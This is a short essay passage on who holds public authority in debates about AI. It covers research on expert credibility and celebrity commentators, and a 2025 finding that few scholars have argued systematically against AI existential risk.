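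Public authority on AI doesn't always follow technical knowledge, either. In a thesis completed at Edinburgh in 2022, Vassilis Galanos used historical research and interviews with AI specialists to study how imagined futures affect present decisions and which experts people find credible. An earlier article by Galanos examined the influence of prominent commentators such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, whose reputations came from other fields. Such commentators can make sound arguments about AI, but their fame isn't a reason to believe those arguments.

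*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds hardly any scholarly work that systematically argues against existential risk from AI. Sceptics more often make their case in interviews and blog posts. This might be because good objections are scarce, or because people who think the subject is silly don't spend years writing about it. Donors who want to know which explanation is right could pay capable sceptics to write out their best objections in full.
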